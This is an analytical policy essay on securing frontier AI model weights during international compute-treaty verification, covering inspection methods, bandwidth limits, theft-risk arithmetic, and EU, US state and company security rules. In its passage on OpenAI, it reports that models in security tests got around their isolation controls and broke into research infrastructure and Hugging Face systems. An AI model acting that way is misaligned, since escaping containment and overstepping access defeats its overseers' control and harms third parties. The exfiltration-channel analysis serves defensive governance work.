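It is hard to estimate how much productivity researchers would lose by working on isolated networks, and Anthropic's view has changed. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to measure the loss. It had prioritised other work over adding matching physical security, but it planned to move some inference into isolated environments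 in the near future. Starting with inference makes sense because answering a request requires much less contact with the outside world than research does.

### The timetable

Thiergart and colleagues' schedule looks slow next to Anthropic's expectations for its own models:

| Date | What should or could happen |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Anthropic's target for central records of all its critical AI development, with AI systems checking them for threats |
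| Early 2027 | The earliest that Anthropic finds it plausible for its models to fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams |
| July 2027 | Anthropic's target for a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements |
| 2028 or 2029 | Thiergart and colleagues' target for making SL5 available |
| Up to six months after a company decides to adopt SL5 | SL5 in operation, if the company has prepared |

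If Anthropic is right about the early date, a model that needs SL5 could exist a year or more before SL5 does. The improvements planned for July 2027 would help. Anthropic describes them as a major hardening of its systems, but does not claim they will stop the most capable states. It also warns that it can't guarantee any particular level of protection against future attackers.

The six-month figure applies to a developer that has prepared for the switch. A developer that has chosen the wrong buildings, or chips without the necessary protections, might have to replace them first.

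Proposals meant to take effect immediately would therefore begin without SL5. In the appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues want the largest chip clusters monitored on the first day. Suppose the treaty took effect in January 2027. If SL5 became available at the start of 2028 and developers needed the full six months to adopt it, the weights would lack that protection for 18 months. If SL5 became available at the end of 2029, the gap would be three and a half years. With a 20 per cent chance of theft in every two-year period, the risk of at least one theft before SL5 was in place would be about 15 per cent in the first case and 32 per cent in the second.

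Delaying new training does not close this gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic has put off its next frontier training run until at least January 2027. A delay like this gives security staff more time before a stronger model exists, but Model 2 and Mythos 5 already need protection.

Governments could reduce the risk before SL5 is ready if the dangerous model doesn't have to be run. The developer could encrypt the weights, store them offline and divide the key among several people, so that no single employee could unlock them. This would be much easier than protecting a model that answers millions of requests a day. But it would mean giving up the model's benefits until then, and other countries would have to trust that the developer had not kept a second copy.

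## Does verification make weights easier to steal?

Verification can make theft easier, because compute accounting requires a developer to open its data centres to outsiders and their equipment. A security team wants as few outsiders and as little outside equipment as possible near the weights. Inspectors need enough access to establish what thousands of chips have been doing, and some inspectors may work for the state that most wants the model.

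Scher and colleagues accept this risk. They list several downsides of their draft treaty, including that it "risks leaking sensitive information due to verification", the loss of America's lead in AI, and the costs to industry. They still think the treaty is worthwhile because a race to superintelligence would be worse. Other proposals require similar access. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, seven of which call for on-site inspectors.

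### Physical inspection

To count chips, inspectors have to see them and read their serial numbers. They would also point cameras at the chips to show whether anyone removes or alters one, and watch what passes through the doors. None of this requires them to look at a model, and nobody can memorise terabytes of weights. But a visitor could prepare a later theft by learning how the guards work and which employees have access, or by leaving a device behind.

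Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where the host's representatives accompany inspectors throughout a visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer secrets unrelated to AI.

Letting inspectors talk to staff is riskier than letting them count chips. Baker and colleagues want employees to meet inspectors regularly in person so that whistleblowers can come forward, and would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed list. But foreign officials could also use private meetings to recruit employees as spies, so a developer that vets its staff to SL5 standards would have good reason to object to such meetings.

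### Re-running declared work

A count of chips doesn't show what they were used for. To prove that, an operator can keep a record of each training run, including the training data, the settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. Inspectors then choose short segments of the run at random, repeat them and compare the results with the record.

This check exposes the weights directly, because repeating a segment of training requires them. Whoever controls the computers used to repeat it could copy the model. The archive of saved weights also needs protection. Scher and Thiergart suggest that by the time states need a treaty, this material could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. They propose keeping it encrypted except inside a mutually trusted data centre, which would report only whether the declared work was genuine.

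### The mutually trusted data centre

Both sides would have to trust that such a facility wouldn't leak what they brought into it or falsify the results. It could be fairly small, since repeating a few segments takes much less computing than the original run. Scher and Thiergart suggest that it might need a new building in a neutral country. Deciding what to put in the facility is a harder problem.

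Suppose the United States and China fill the building with American-designed chips. Chinese officials would have to consider that an American agency might have altered them to record Chinese models or to approve a forbidden American training run. American officials would have the same fears about Chinese chips. Neither side could easily tell by examining a chip whether it had been altered, because a chip has billions of components and depends on a long chain of suppliers. Scher and Thiergart name Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel among the companies where someone might introduce a weakness. Most organisations can ignore this danger, but a treaty has to withstand states that can mount OC5 operations. Processors with openly published designs exist, but they are far slower than leading AI chips.

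Inspectors could avoid using the operator's type of chip by having the operator convert its code to run on the inspectors' chips, but in many cases the results would then match only approximately. Inspectors could also simulate the operator's chips on hardware they trust, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this would cost about 10,000 times as much as running the real chips, so it would be practical only for very small samples.

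This is why Scher and Thiergart estimate that a trusted data centre might take one to six years of collaboration. The quicker versions would strictly limit how much information can leave and have staff live on site with little outside contact, which would depend more on political will than on new chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, similarly finds that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build a mutually verified facility and install monitoring hardware elsewhere.

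Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could divide control. The inspectors would supply, guard and operate the chips, while the host would control the space around them. The host would block unauthorised cables and radio signals, search people as they left and supervise what appeared on the screens. If the inspectors' chips secretly copied a model, it would be hard to get the copy out. The host couldn't tamper with the chips because the inspectors would be guarding them. Someone could still bribe a guard, but Baker and colleagues observe that developers already run that risk in their own data centres.

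### Network monitoring

Inspectors could also attach taps, which record data travelling between chips or servers, and compare the recordings with the declared work. During training, this traffic can include updates to every weight in the model. A tap with a hidden transmitter would therefore be well suited to spying, and one that could interfere with the traffic might be used to sabotage the run.

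Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, published design for the taps. The host would scan the taps, take a random sample apart and physically restrict what they could transmit. But the taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the inspectors have the key. Encryption inside a data centre protects against a thief who has already got in, so a developer might have to weaken that defence to pass the check. Sensors that measure power or heat reveal much less to a spy, but they also give inspectors only a rough idea of what the chips are doing.

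### Temporary access to code

Power measurements are easier to interpret if inspectors know what permitted work looks like. Otherwise, an operator could disguise one activity as another. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, training uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and inference uses 20 per cent, so an operator could make training resemble inference by running it at half speed.

Under one proposal, inspectors would read the code for a permitted task while measuring the chips that run it. The measurements would serve as a signature of that task. After that, inspectors would only check that the chips still match the signature, and would ask for the code again only if something changes.

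The inspectors would learn how the model is built and how the developer runs it efficiently. They could remember these techniques but not the weights, so this check is more likely to expose research ideas than the model file. The operator could still keep its sensitive data private, because a model should produce almost the same signature whether it is answering questions about sport or cybersecurity.

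Scher and Thiergart also suggest that inspectors live on site for a time and have limited contact with home. If AI is advancing quickly, their knowledge might be out of date within months or a couple of years. That safeguard would be weaker during a halt on development, because their knowledge would stay current for longer.

### Checks built into chips

Chips could do some of the inspectors' work. With a feature called Confidential Computing, the developer encrypts the weights and the inspectors encrypt their tests, so that only an agreed program on a particular chip can read them. The chip runs the program and signs the result, and neither side sees the other's material.

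These features can also improve security. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of attestation, where a chip proves to outsiders that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. A developer has its own reasons to want this proof. The UK AI Security Institute has used existing versions of Confidential Computing in a trial of private safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues.

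The danger is that everyone relies on the chip, which may be easy to break. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break an Intel security component in 2020, despite its high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Engineers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

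In a treaty, the chip also has to resist its owner, who can open the case and probe it. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that Nvidia did not design its version to withstand advanced physical attacks. Until states can test better hardware thoroughly, built-in checks are more useful as an extra layer of security than as the only protection for the weights against a rival.

### Limits on bandwidth

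Some checks avoid the problem because they require less access. For example, to confirm that a data centre consists of small pods of chips with slow connections between them, inspectors need to see the cables and switches, but not any code, data or weights.

Scher and Thiergart estimate the data traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model with 405 billion weights. In ordinary training, each pod of 128 chips would have to send about 131 gigabytes per second to the others. A pod answering questions in text needs to send at most about 85 kilobytes per second, some 1.5 million times less. Newer training methods might reduce the training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second. They therefore suggest a limit of 1 million bits (125 kilobytes) per second, which would make training about a hundred times slower even with the newer methods.

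The same limit slows theft, but it applies to each pod separately, and a data centre with 20,000 chips has about 156 pods. If a thief could use every pod's full allowance to send data out, the total would be 156 million bits per second, enough to copy the hypothetical 5-terabyte model in about three days. Protecting the weights requires a much tighter cap on the site as a whole.

Loading a model creates another opportunity for theft. At 1 million bits per second, Llama would take about 75 days to load, so Scher and Thiergart would let each pod switch to full speed occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. At a typical full speed of 400 billion bits per second, a thief could copy the 812-gigabyte model out of the pod in 16 seconds. The switch would be much safer if it sped up only incoming data. Scher and Thiergart recommend setting separate limits for incoming and outgoing data, though for efficiency.

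### Checks that return only a verdict

Inspectors can also run a detailed test if they take away only the answer. Suppose they run 10,000 tests a day and each sends out one bit, for pass or fail. Even if a spy controlled every bit, copying the 5-terabyte model would take about 11 million years. The host could also dispute a verdict that looked wrong.

Research ideas are harder to protect this way. The same 10,000 bits a day could carry about 1,250 characters of text, enough to describe a valuable training technique within a week. The host would therefore have to check the content of the verdicts as well as their number.

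*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) takes the idea furthest, suggesting that some data centres could have no outside connection and release only short statements of compliance that other states could verify.

AI chips do many low-precision calculations in parallel, and small differences in their order can slightly change the result. Someone cheating could hide information in those differences and blame the hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors can reproduce a model's output down to the last bit if the operator reports a few details of the set-up, especially how many requests the chips were processing together. With those details, a pass-or-fail test can treat any mismatch as a failure.

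### Letting each side keep its own chips

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a method for two sides that don't trust each other's chips. Each side would bring hardware it trusts, re-run the same samples of work on it, and compare results with the other. The comparison would take place under controlled conditions, and in the preferred version the computers would have no outside connection. Confidential data would never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

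Cankaya thinks engineers could in principle build the system from parts already on sale, avoiding years of joint chip design. But the host would have to let inspectors physically confirm that the wiring and devices were correct, though they wouldn't need to examine the inside of every chip. The host would presumably also have to keep or destroy the rival's computer afterwards, because it would have handled the weights.

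*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes how to record the evidence. Every cable into or out of the data centre would pass through a splitter, a passive optical device that diverts some of the light to a tap. The tap would turn the data into hashes, short fingerprints that don't reveal the original. Inspectors could later pick any fingerprint and require the operator to submit the matching data for a confidential check. A gateway would remove signals hidden in the timing of messages or in their technical headers. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

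This system could also catch thieves. Suppose the service in the earlier example, which sends out 4 terabytes of text a day, has inspectors re-run 300 equal, randomly chosen portions of each day's output. A thief who disguised the 5-terabyte model as text would have to send as much as the service does in 1.25 days, so about 375 checks would include stolen data, however slowly the thief worked. To have an even chance of avoiding every check, the thief would have to stop after about 9 gigabytes, less than a five-hundredth of the model.

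But inspectors check the data only after it has left, so on a fast connection the whole file could be gone before they had checked anything. A developer would still need a cap on outgoing data, set low enough for the checks to keep up.

### Fewer places to watch

Keeping the weights at a few secure sites makes inspection easier and theft harder. If a model runs in 50 data centres, inspectors have to cover all 50, each with its own staff, visitors and equipment. For illustration, if each site had a 2 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one loss would be 64 per cent with 50 sites and 6 per cent with three. But concentration also makes each remaining site a more attractive target for spies and an easier one for sabotage.

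It also helps inspectors confirm that every copy of a model has the required screening. Scher and Thiergart describe a program that would read all of a model's inputs and outputs and report only whether they were permitted. One country would write the program and another would have to run it. They estimate the program would add less than 10 per cent to the cost of inference. The program could miss many violations and still be useful, because a serious project would need many requests and inspectors would have to catch only one.

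Foreign inspectors can even provide some security that a developer can't. By monitoring the traffic and the doors, they make it harder for the host government to copy the weights secretly. Scher and Thiergart note that joint monitoring of network traffic could reduce the risk of anyone moving weights improperly.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities. That would leave fewer places to run a large model, so a rule on containing weights would be a fairly small addition to the treaty.

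### Could an SL5 site admit a rival's inspectors?

An SL5 site could probably admit a rival's inspectors to count chips and check wiring. The developer could encrypt the weights and switch off the machines before the inspectors arrived, then escort them throughout the visit. It would have to search the rooms afterwards. This would be expensive and interrupt service, but the inspectors wouldn't need to see a model.

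Surprise visits would be more difficult, because the developer would have less time to secure the weights. Six of the eight proposals include challenge inspections, which inspectors can demand when they suspect a violation. Advance notice of these inspections would protect the weights but also give a cheating developer time to hide evidence. A compromise might be to let inspectors seal the exits and watch the outgoing cables immediately, then wait outside the most sensitive rooms while the developer locks the weights away.

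A rival's computer could re-run work at an SL5 site only if the computer stayed in a sealed room and nothing but its verdicts left the room. Giving foreign inspectors open-ended access to code, or their own connection to the machines that hold the weights, would be hard to reconcile with SL5, because the host would be letting in the kind of attacker that SL5 is supposed to stop.

The conflict is likely to be worst in a treaty's first years. Scher and Thiergart emphasise that states can often make up for missing verification technology by allowing more access, such as letting inspectors read code. A treaty that started in 2027 would have to rely heavily on such access, when OpenAI and Anthropic may not even have reached SL3. It would be safer to begin with chip counts and bandwidth limits, and to switch hardware off and verify that it stays off when inspectors can't settle a case any other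 way, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. Re-running work that involves the most valuable weights could wait until both sides had a sealed room they were willing to use.

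## What do current laws and company policies require?

The European Union, California and New York all have AI laws triggered by training compute, but none requires a developer to protect model weights at SL4 or SL5. The EU comes closest, with rules that imply roughly SL3. The two American laws require a large developer to publish and follow a plan for protecting its weights, but the developer decides how much protection the plan provides. SL4 appears in company policies, though mostly as advice to the whole industry.

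These laws also have higher compute thresholds than the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas the EU's rules start at 10²⁵ and the American ones at 10²⁶. Training a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 used, would be illegal under the treaty, but the model would fall below the compute thresholds at which the three laws require developers to protect the weights.

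### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty to achieve a result is stronger than a duty to publish a plan, but "adequate" doesn't specify which attackers a company must stop.

A code of practice supplies some of the missing detail. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. Signing is optional, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

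Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory sorts risks into tiers and describes the security it would need at each tier. If it finds a model's risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risk again. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same model.

The code is more specific about unreleased models. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, lists several of the required controls:

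- a secure internal register of every device and location that stores the weights
- measures to stop people from copying weights to devices the company doesn't manage
- protection for weights in storage and in transit
- restricted access to data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices

An inspector could check all of these. The register would be particularly useful for a treaty, because the draft by Scher and colleagues requires states to register chips but not copies of models.

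Signatories must also name the attackers they are defending against. The list must include insiders and non-state outsiders, which roughly matches RAND's OC3 and therefore implies SL3. It must also include any other attackers the company expects. A frontier developer could hardly claim that it doesn't expect attacks from foreign intelligence services, so regulators could argue for more than SL3, even though the code doesn't name a level.

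The code often expects companies to use at least the state of the art. This helps bring weaker companies up to the standard of the best, but no developer has reached SL5 for the others to copy.

The EU's AI Office supervises compliance with these rules. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models, order recalls and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, according to the law firm BCLP, and a theft of frontier weights would surely count as one.

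The AI Office may not have enough staff to check a company's defences. The independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. If the office had to examine hundreds of models, it would have less time for the few that a state would seriously try to steal.

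### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, to which the governor signed amendments in March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The two laws have nearly identical rules on weights. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Both require only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a security plan.

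New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe in detail how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". That phrase covers everyone from a careless contractor to a foreign intelligence service, and the Act doesn't specify how capable an attacker the company must be able to stop.

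Suppose a developer's framework promises to protect its weights from criminals but makes no promise about states. If a state steals the weights, the developer has probably not broken the rule that it must follow its framework. If another developer promises that two people will approve every access to the weights, and a manager approves access alone, that developer has broken its framework and could face a penalty even if nobody stole anything. The law therefore gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer precise ones.

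The ban on misleading statements is more useful. A large developer may not make a materially false statement about how it implements its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a company published a commitment to SL4 and falsely reported meeting it, the state could sue the company. A foreign government might therefore trust a statement covered by the ban more than an ordinary press release.

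It would have trouble checking the details, though. The Act lets developers redact their published frameworks to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets or national security, as long as they describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but the Act doesn't require anyone to test the defences, for example by having a team try to steal the weights.

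Under the RAISE Act, New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). California's limit is $1 million per violation. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

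These fines are small for the companies concerned. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $300 million, and New York's maximum for a first violation would be $1 million. Building an isolated data centre costs far more than either fine, so the fines alone would not persuade a company to build one.

Both states also count a theft of weights as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a government copied a model and quietly used it for research, these laws would probably not require the developer to tell anyone. New York's strict 72-hour reporting deadline wouldn't apply to this kind of theft, which is the kind that matters most to a compute treaty.

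In New York, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and renewing it at least every two years. The statement currently covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts. Legislators could also require proof that the developer meets a given security level, which would make the filing more like a licence.

The table compares the compute-triggered rules.

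| Law | Trigger | Attackers named | Implied RAND level | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | 10²⁵ FLOP | Insiders, non-state outsiders and any others the company expects | About SL3 | EU AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million | "Internal or external parties" | None | State authorities, mainly from documents | $1 million per violation |
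| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same | None | State authorities, mainly from documents | $1 million, then $3 million |

### The withdrawn export rule

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, just before companies would have had to comply with most of it.

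A licence requirement mainly restrains companies that obey the law. It could have stopped an American developer from moving its weights to a poorly protected data centre abroad, leaving fewer places where a thief might find them. A spy would have ignored it, though. The authorities can punish a spy under export law if they catch one, but the licence requirement wouldn't have made American data centres any harder to break into.

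### Federal proposals in 2026

Federal policy since then has been harder to assess. On 1 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a bipartisan draft of a Great American AI Act that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan produced around the same time. As a draft bill, it is not legally binding.

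The White House also has a framework for reviewing frontier models, but it was still secret in September. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read it, while open-source developers had largely been left out. Even if the framework contains a strict rule on weights, China could not rely on a rule it hasn't seen.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes federal rules that would go further than any of the laws above. Government agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards that each level requires, much as the United States already does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would test whether the safeguards prevent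 theft as well as misuse.

This would be a binding duty to reach a security level, and someone would check compliance. The agencies would still have to connect the hazard scale, which measures how much harm a model could do, to RAND's scale, which measures how capable a thief the defences can stop. The proposed hazard scale covers weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. It doesn't list automated AI research separately, although that ability would give a state one of its strongest reasons to steal a model.

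### Anthropic's plans and its advice to everyone else

Companies' security policies are more specific than legislation, but companies can change them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. RAND's SL4 appears only among the recommendations.

| What a model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Recommendation for the industry |
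|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert-backed teams make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams | Ambitious security research and central records of all critical AI development | Roughly SL4, and controls on insiders with the highest access |

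Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that this could backfire. If one careful developer stopped to build better protections while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply only if it can be confident its competitors are doing the same.

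This argument is stronger for pausing than for security. A company that protects its weights well keeps that model from thieves even if its rivals do nothing. But the protection makes its work slower and less convenient, and the thief may steal a similar model from a rival. So SL4 at one company would be useful, but much less useful than SL4 at every company.

For automated research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that theft won't significantly help anyone, including teams backed by "top-tier states", cause a catastrophe. It says this would likely require security roughly in line with SL4, but SL4 isn't meant to stop a state that makes stealing the model a top priority.

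Anthropic would have developers protect their model weights from the strongest attackers outside a credible safety regime, but wouldn't require parties inside the regime to protect their weights from each other. If the United States and China both belonged, SL4 could be enough to protect weights from the states that didn't.

Anthropic's exception to the requirement to protect model weights works if the regime ensures that every member uses every model safely, including any it has stolen. A treaty that mostly counts chips can't ensure this, because a member could run a stolen copy on too few chips for inspectors to notice. Members of such a treaty would still have to protect their weights from each other, but the exception would remove the requirement to do so just when the treaty depended on it.

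Anthropic's security goals are not binding. It describes them as public goals that it will grade itself against, and it has already revised some. For example, it moved the first deadline for its research on extreme security from May to September 2026 so that staff could work on broader improvements first. Anthropic explained the change publicly, and it may well have been the right decision. But another country couldn't rely on these deadlines when planning a treaty, because Anthropic can change them on its own.

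Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its policy, such as those in SB 53. Missing a goal in the policy might therefore have no legal consequences.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Stelling and colleagues found that the version they graded described security measures in detail for High models but not for Critical ones. This became a practical problem in 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August after its model Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cyber attacks.

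The breach in that title happened during OpenAI's own security tests. Its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A framework concerned with theft by people may therefore miss the possibility that a model inside the company helps to move weights out.

Google refers to RAND's scale most explicitly of the three, though it too presents its security levels as recommendations for the whole field. Neither Google nor Anthropic recommends SL5 for automated AI research.

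### What independent graders found

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The scores rate the written frameworks rather than the companies' practices, so a company with excellent security would score badly if its framework were vague, and a company could score well for good measures it ignored. Anthropic's score is for a version of its policy from before the 2026 rewrite.

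The scores on security are more informative than the totals, because the graders judged the goal and the measures separately. A goal specifies which attackers the company should be able to stop, and the measures are how it will stop them. Some companies were clear about one and vague about the other:

- Meta scored 75 per cent for describing its security goals and 10 per cent for its measures.
- OpenAI scored 10 per cent for its goals and 40 per cent for its measures.
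- Google scored 75 per cent for its goals, helped by its references to RAND's levels and its reasons for choosing them.
- G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had the clearest goals, at 90 per cent. For its most dangerous models, it aims to make theft highly unlikely even for state-sponsored attackers.
- Amazon had the most detailed measures, at 74 per cent, and named particular encryption standards. xAI and Naver scored zero.

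A treaty would need both a goal and a list of measures. Inspectors would need the list to know what to look for and the goal to judge whether the measures were sufficient.

There was even less evidence that the measures work. Amazon scored 50 per cent on this because it uses mathematical methods to verify some of its protections. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantial role for outside experts in checking whether security was good enough, but each scored 25 per cent. Anthropic mentioned independent audits but did not require them.

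Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own practices than at letting outsiders hold those companies accountable. This is a serious weakness in the American state laws, which rely on these frameworks. A court can enforce "we will encrypt the weights with this standard" much more easily than "we will take appropriate precautions".

### What the companies ask governments to require

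In June 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI asked for federal rules stricter in some respects than the state laws. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its Advanced AI Framework that the rules cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. Over time, it would add a capability threshold, since dangerous models may become cheaper to train.

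These developers would have to maintain a security programme that covers weights, training systems and internal development. They would have to test their defences regularly, including against insiders, and tell a government agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and whether they had fixed them. Outside evaluators with special access to models would also need suitable security. Anthropic also supports trials in which government agencies run or take part in the tests.

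Its definition of a reportable theft is much better than the state laws' definition. A developer would have to report any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights within 15 days of discovering it, even if no one had been hurt. The agency would then share the report with other parts of the federal government and the national laboratories.

Anthropic asks for security "scaled to the consequences of compromise" but doesn't specify a security level. It mentions sophisticated state attackers as a reason to protect weights. A strict regulator could read this as requiring SL5 for a model that automates AI research, while a lenient one could accept much less. Anthropic lists civil penalties for failing to do evaluations, publish a framework or report incidents, and for misrepresenting compliance, but none specifically for weak security.

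OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls for companies to "implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights". This would require them to protect the weights, not only to describe their protections. It also calls for annual independent audits and periodic technical assessments that would include model security. Because it doesn't specify a level of security, auditors could check whether a company had protections but would have little basis for calling them insufficient.

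OpenAI wants the federal rules to build on SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, a similar Illinois law, and to replace state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept replacing state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own proposal.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* extended the request to more organisations, proposing that governments require developers, users, companies that host models and businesses that offer AI services to secure the systems they control. Including hosts makes sense because a developer's weights can be stolen from another company's data centre even if its own offices are well protected.

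OpenAI has also promised proposals for controlling the pace of frontier development, and Anthropic plans to publish its own by 15 January 2027. Either company could use its proposals to specify how secure model weights must be for a limit on training to work. If Congress passed the companies' June proposals as written, a regulator would still have to decide which attackers a developer must be able to keep out.

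## How could a treaty make weight security enforceable?

A treaty would have to specify the attackers that weights must be protected against, in terms a rival government could check. Nuclear law is the natural place to look for a model, because states have spent decades counting and guarding dangerous material.

### What nuclear law offers

Nuclear treaties deal separately with counting material and guarding it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to build them. These checks, called safeguards, resemble compute accounting in that a state declares what it has and inspectors look for discrepancies, but they don't test whether a thief could break in.

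A different treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, covers protection against theft. An amendment to it requires each state to pass suitable laws, name a responsible authority and apply 12 "fundamental principles" (European Commission, 2006). Each state remains responsible for its own arrangements. The amendment's preamble leaves responsibility for military material to the state that possesses it (Government of Canada). A similar provision in an AI treaty would exempt any model held by an army or intelligence agency.

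The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011) gives the practical detail. This guidance isn't binding, and it lets each state choose between prescribing measures and setting performance goals, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025) by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security. Since 1995, the IAEA has also offered advisory missions that compare a country's protection with the convention and the guidance (Stanley Center, 2019).

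Trade can make the IAEA's security guidance binding. Some bilateral agreements require it for any material supplied under them, according to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series*. Under a similar US export rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Physical security standards*, the recipient government promises in writing that its protection is at least comparable to the IAEA guidance. American officials check this through visits and other sources, judge the country as a whole, and keep that judgement under review.

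A country that exports AI chips could sell large clusters only to states that protect the weights stored on them. This would work well with states that depend on imported chips, but much less well with China, which makes some of its own.

The nuclear precedent suggests that states will accept a general duty to guard dangerous things, and that suppliers can enforce detailed standards. It offers little support for having international inspectors certify a superpower's defences. Nuclear security rules also mainly address criminals, terrorists and insiders, whereas a compute treaty must guard against another member's intelligence service.

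Unlike stolen uranium, a copied file also leaves no gap that an inventory could reveal, because the original stays in place. Article 5 of the convention, reproduced by NTI, requires states to name a contact point for coordinating recovery and response after a theft. Police can seize a stolen file, as they can stolen uranium, but they can't know whether they have found every copy.

### Which models would the duty cover?

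A compute threshold is the simplest way to define which models' weights must be secured. But the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover many models whose weights are already public. Guarding those weights would be pointless, so the requirement would have to be limited to models whose weights are unpublished.

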